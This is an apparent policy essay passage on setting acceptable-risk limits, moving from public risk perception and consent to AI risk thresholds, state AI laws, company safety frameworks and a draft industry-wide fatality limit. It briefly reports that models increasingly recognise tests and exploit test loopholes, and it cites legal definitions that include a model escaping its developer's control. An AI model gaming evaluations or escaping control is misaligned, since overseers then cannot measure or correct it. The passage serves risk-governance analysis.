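One argument against letting public fear guide safety spending is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* (1990) that society gives too much weight to unlikely but striking dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about cars and diet. Shrader-Frechette, who takes the other side, reports that American safety rules implied spending $30,000 per life saved for car passengers and $5 million for steelworkers, so the money needed to save one steelworker could have saved about 167 car passengers.

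In his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, described a company that fought a lawsuit over whether to spend $9.3 million on the last part of a waste clean-up in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised this to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer blamed such spending on a cycle in which alarmed voters push legislators into rigid rules. He proposed a small, independent group of civil servants who could move money to where it would save more lives.

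Cass Sunstein worries mainly that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. An official who followed such preferences would spend nearly as much on a remote danger as on an almost certain one. Sunstein wants officials to use cost-benefit analysis as a check on fear. He accepts that officials should respect people's values, but not their factual mistakes.

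Slovic replies that the public has a broader idea of risk than experts do, and that counting only deaths is also a value judgement. Shrader-Frechette develops this into an argument about consent. She admits many people know little science, but thinks they can reasonably refuse a danger that others impose on them without their free and informed agreement. What experts call "actual risk" is usually an average yearly probability of death, and an average does not show who bears the danger and who profits.

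The Health Council of the Netherlands took a similar view of the Dutch limits in *Risk is more than just a number* (1996). Its committee insisted that analysts should not decide alone which features of a risk to report. It would keep strict numerical limits for routine problems. For dangers that are widespread, long-lasting, poorly understood and tied to something important to society, it wanted the government to ask each group how it would divide the risks and benefits, and to take extra precautions if the damage would be irreversible. The extinction case would have all the features of this second category.

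Economists have a particular reason to consider the public's views on risk, because cost-benefit analysis assumes that each person is the best judge of his or her own welfare. Linnerooth-Bayer points out that an official who simply maximises lives saved has dropped this assumption, unless people care only about their odds of survival.

Checking whether people have the facts right can partly settle the dispute. For *Divergent Reactions to Risk*, Friedman surveyed about 3,000 Americans on 100 dangers. Their ranking of the dangers by deaths closely matched the true one (a correlation of 0.82). But these beliefs explained little about which dangers they wanted the government to tackle. Their views on which victims most deserved protection, and on what government should do, explained much more. This is good evidence that ignorance does not explain every odd priority.

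The public may still misjudge some risks, especially those of a danger with no record. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes an experiment in which Americans designed a low-carbon electricity supply from information about emissions and health risks. The half who saw the names of the technologies chose about 40% less nuclear power than the half who did not. Sunstein could call this a bias, since the stated health risks were identical. Slovic could answer that the name brought to mind things the figures left out, such as waste and the worst possible accident. To find out who was right, the researchers would have to give both groups that information and see whether the gap closed.

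Opinion about AI may be particularly unstable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% in one evening at a Harvard talk on AI risk, and that the estimates of people who knew least about the subject moved most. A regulator should not loosen or tighten a limit because of such a shift. The audience's views on consent and fairness could still deserve weight, because they do not depend on getting the probability right.

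### Putting consent and dread into the numbers

Britain already sets different nuclear limits for chosen and imposed risks. The limit for workers is ten times the limit for the public, a far smaller gap than Starr's factor of 1,000.

The Dutch engineer Han Vrijling and colleagues proposed setting the highest acceptable yearly risk to one person at 1 in 10,000 multiplied by a factor β. This factor is 100 for risks people choose freely for their own benefit, such as mountaineering, about 1 for driving, and 0.01 for an imposed danger that brings them no benefit. The last value gives 1 in a million, the Dutch legal limit for homes near hazardous sites.

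For AI, the choice of β can decide whether the risk is acceptable. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk comes to about 50 micromorts a year, and the AI specialists' to about 380. If AI is treated as an imposed danger with no benefit, the limit is 1 micromort, and both estimates are far above it. If AI is treated like driving, the limit is 100, and only the superforecasters' estimate is within it. The invented extinction case, at 500 micromorts, would be acceptable only with a β of at least 5, which seems hard to justify for people who have never used AI.

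Dread has proved harder to value in money. HSE has valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual amount, because people seem willing to pay more to avoid it. But when Susan Chilton and colleagues (2002) asked Britons to choose between safety programmes, participants valued preventing a death in a fire, on the railways or on the road similarly, though people fear some of these dangers more than others. A hazard's dread score is therefore a poor guide to how much more to spend on reducing it.

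Offering people money to accept a danger can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste store. About 51% said they would accept it. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about 25%. Some residents probably saw accepting the store as a civic duty, but judged it a bad deal once they were offered money.

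Sweden instead gave the town of Östhammar a veto over a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel, and in 2020 the town's council voted 38 to 7 to accept the store. The town already had a nuclear power station, so its residents were used to the industry and many depended on it for work. A veto also requires defining who is at risk. In the extinction case that would be everyone alive, and one country's vote could not give consent for everyone else.

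## Writing a risk limit into AI laws and company policies

A legislature or company must put a limit on AI risk in writing before anyone can enforce it. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 that criminals use a model to kill more than 50 people. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Laws often regulate models based on the computing power used to train them. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only as a first filter, because it is a poor guide to danger.

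### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. Its analysts expect one serious attempt every ten years, or 0.1 a year. The model may then raise an attacker's chance of success by at most:

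0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

The analysts set the capability threshold at the level of biological skill at which a model would give that much help. If filters stopped nine in ten attackers from getting the help, the company could release a more skilled model, one that raised the chance of success by 1 percentage point for the attackers who still got it.

The weak step is estimating how much a model's skill would help an attacker. Even if no attacker could succeed without the model, the company would need about 3,000 realistic attempts without a success to show, by the rule of three, that the model raised an attacker's chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points. In practice, experts have to estimate the increase, as they did in SaferAI's risk models of cybercrime.

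A company could also compare a risk estimate directly with the risk threshold before each release, which is how most other industries use such limits. Koessler and colleagues would allow this as an extra check, in case a capability threshold is badly set or out of date.

### Whether risk thresholds are worth having

Capability thresholds for different dangers can permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Suppose a company's limit on its models' hacking skill allows 100 expected deaths a year and its limit on their biological skill allows one. Moving some safety staff from biology to hacking would probably save lives, but the company can't see this until it measures both dangers in the same unit. Koessler and colleagues admit that the company could find the mismatch from risk estimates alone, but a risk threshold would also oblige it to act.

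A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to excuse whatever risk it finds, which it has a strong reason to do if it has spent heavily on the model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations following standard risk management choose their criteria at the planning stage, before they identify or analyse any risks.

Risk thresholds let companies choose the cheapest safeguards that work, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But they make the regulator's job harder, because checking a risk estimate takes much more expertise than checking whether a company has installed a required filter.

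The main objection is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. In 2024 they considered capability tests much less uncertain than risk estimates, but that advantage has probably shrunk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities.

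Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that a developer can't foresee all the consequences or fairly be held responsible for them. A regulator can deal with this by specifying which effects count toward the limit. Koessler and colleagues think the case for a threshold is strongest where a single event could do great harm and no other company between the developer and the harm could be held accountable.

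Many people are also uncomfortable naming an acceptable number of deaths. But a company that releases a model has already accepted some risk, whether or not it has stated how much.

### The incentive to estimate low

If a release depends on an estimate being under the limit, the company gains from a low estimate, and it can get one without lying. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and five experts give these answers:

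- 1 in 100,000
- 1 in 50,000
- 1 in 20,000
- 1 in 10,000
- 1 in 500

The median is 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. The mean is about 1 in 2,300, which is more than four times the limit. The mean is the right choice if all five experts are equally credible, but a company could argue that the median stops one eccentric answer from skewing the result. A regulator should therefore choose the method before anyone sees the answers.

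Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also give each assessor only one step of an attack to estimate, such as acquiring the materials or releasing the weapon. An assessor who doesn't know the total can't easily aim for a figure just under the limit. But the assessors' biases would still multiply. If five assessors each put their step 30% too low, the final estimate is 0.7⁵, or about a sixth, of what it should be.

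### How laws define severe harm

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to either of these results in a single incident:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

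The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same figures and list. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

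Both laws specify how severe a harm must be, but not how probable. The invented extinction case far exceeds the threshold for deaths, but neither law specifies whether a yearly chance of 5 in 10,000 is "material". The invented quality-of-life case falls outside both laws because it involves no deaths, serious injuries or property damage, although the harm would be valued at £702 million or more using the Treasury's prices. A chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate deaths a year would also fall outside both laws, because no single incident would kill more than 50 people.

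Legislators chose the figure of 50. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of an advanced model and its developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

The figures describe a kind of harm but do not forbid anything. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds it has chosen for identifying dangerous capabilities. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

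The European Union comes closer to requiring a risk threshold. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the code must describe and justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define tiers of risk, outline the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the developer may add risk estimates to them.

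Under Commitment 4 of the code, which the website *AI Act Documents* reproduces, the developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable and so whether to go ahead. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The code doesn't set an acceptable number of deaths or an acceptable probability, so two developers could sign it and accept very different levels of risk.

### What companies have committed to

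*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

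The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

On risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, every company scored below 25%. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company combined a severity with a probability. Some at least gave figures for severity:

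| | Severity | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | none stated |
| EU code | each developer sets its own criteria | each developer sets its own criteria |
| OpenAI | thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | none stated |
| xAI, for misuse | more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | none stated |

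Low scores do not prove that the companies are careless. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with good private practices and a short document would score badly. They also took their criteria from a model of risk management that some of them had helped to write, so low scores partly reflect differences in how companies organise their work. But the finding about probability hardly depends on the scoring, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

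A 2026 revision of the text keeps the original scores. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

Other companies have made their limits vaguer with less explanation. Google DeepMind's policy once gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version of the policy removed the number and kept the word "substantially".

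Companies typically describe the risk they would accept with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", according to Stelling and colleagues. Such words make it hard to compare models. Suppose a company rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, as "very low" for one model and "low" for the next. Readers would know that the company thought the risk had risen, but not by how much. If "very low" meant 1 in a million per year and "low" meant 1 in 10,000 per year, the risk would be 100 times higher. Without numbers, nobody can add the two models' risks together or compare either with the risk from a nuclear reactor.

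### How small increases in risk add up

Marginal risk is the increase in risk over a chosen baseline. It is a sensible measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because a developer should not have to answer for attacks that would have happened anyway. The increase should be stated in absolute terms because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

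The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 1% yearly chance without AI, and a rule lets each new model raise the existing risk by a tenth:

| Models released | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous model, percentage points | Increase over a world without AI, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 | 0.61 |
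| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 6.73% | 0.61 | 5.73 |

Every model complies with the rule, but an attack is almost seven times as likely after 20 releases. A limit of 0.1 percentage points per model would slow the rise, but the chance would still reach 3% after 20 releases.

Measuring a model's added risk against a baseline that includes competitors' models makes this worse. Suppose two companies each have a model whose release would raise the risk by 1 percentage point, and releasing both would raise it no more than releasing one. Each company argues that its rival will release anyway, so its own marginal risk is zero. Both release, and the risk rises by 1 percentage point without either company breaking its own rule.

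Several companies' policies allow this argument. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors, and Meta's limit applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat. OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's that they scored have similar clauses.

The best defence of these clauses is that a careful company may achieve little by holding back alone. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another protects hardly anybody and gives business to less careful rivals. That is a good reason to consider competitors when deciding about one release, but it doesn't justify leaving total risk without a limit. The NRC's guide for reactor changes considers the plant's total risk as well as each increase. An AI regulator could likewise measure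 every increase from a fixed baseline and limit the sum.

### Drafting a limit

A draft limit for fatal AI incidents could read: "In any year, the models of all developers together may add no more than 200 per million to the frequency of incidents that kill more than 50 people." If ten developers shared this limit equally, each could add 20 per million.

Nuclear limits and criterion lines help with some parts of the draft, but they leave a choice open in every row of this table:

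| Part of the limit | Draft | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | one incident that kills more than 50 people | whether much larger disasters need their own limit |
| Probability | 20 per million a year for each developer | how strict to be, and how to share the total |
| Period | deaths caused by one year's use, whenever they occur | what to do about models that nobody can withdraw |
| People counted | everyone in the world, including users | whether users count, and which deaths AI has caused |
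| Estimate | the mean answer of ten outside experts | who is qualified, and how to combine their answers |
| Crossing the limit | no release without the regulator's written permission | whether an uncertain estimate should be able to block a release |

The figure of 50 deaths comes from the two state laws and happens to match the point that fixes the British criterion line. A limit set only at that point would treat 51 deaths and 8 billion deaths alike, so the draft needs a separate limit for extinction. One candidate is 1 in a million a year, the level below which British nuclear regulators call the risk to one person broadly acceptable. An extinction risk at that level would still mean 8,000 expected deaths a year, so a regulator might want a much lower limit.

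The limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people at one industrial site is 200 per million years under the British line, 20 under Hong Kong's upper line and 0.4 under the Dutch line. The draft applies the British limit for one site to the whole AI industry. A regulator could defend a stricter or looser figure, because the lines don't specify how many chemical plants an AI industry is equivalent to.

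The draft uses one limit for every cause of death. American regulators made a similar choice for rocket launches when they replaced separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million. Separate limits would have to be lower, since each would cover only part of the risk.

Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would fit the business year but miss the harm from a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The draft instead counts deaths whenever they occur, as the NRC's cancer objective does. Downloadable models are harder to cover because their developer can't switch them off. The draft could count ten years of use at release, so a downloadable model that added 3 per million a year would count as 30 per million and exceed the developer's share.

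The NRC's limit on prompt deaths covers people within about a mile of a reactor, but an AI model's victims could be anywhere. The draft counts users as well as bystanders, since few users can judge the danger. A death counts only if it would not have happened without the model and follows directly from the model's use. A death in an AI-assisted attack counts, but the death of a worker who became ill after losing a job to AI does not. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar boundary and warn that it can be blurry.

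Reactor operators calculate their own risk, and the NRC reviews the result. An AI estimate depends much more on judgement, so the draft has the regulator choose the experts and commit in advance to using the mean. The experts would need information from developers, who know most about what their models can do, and from governments, which know most about potential attackers.

Suppose a developer's existing models add 12 per million a year, and the experts estimate that a new one would add 15. The total of 27 is over the limit of 20. The developer installs stricter filters, the experts lower their estimate to 6, and the total falls to 18, so the developer may release the model.

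The experts might still think the new model could plausibly add anywhere from 0.1 to 20 per million, a 200-fold range like the one in SaferAI's ransomware model. The true total could then be anywhere from about 12 to 32 per million. This uncertainty is a good reason to let the regulator approve a release above the limit or demand more tests for one slightly below it. Dutch authorities have similar freedom with hazardous sites, but must give reasons when they approve one above the line. The draft should also require the regulator to publish its reasons. Otherwise, it could ignore the limit whenever it was inconvenient.

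The total may also rise above the limit after a release, for example if an incident leads the experts to raise their estimates. The NRC does not automatically close a reactor when this happens. But an AI developer can restrict a model on its own servers much more easily than a utility can replace a power station, so the draft could require the developer to restrict the model within 72 hours, the time New York allows for reporting a critical incident.
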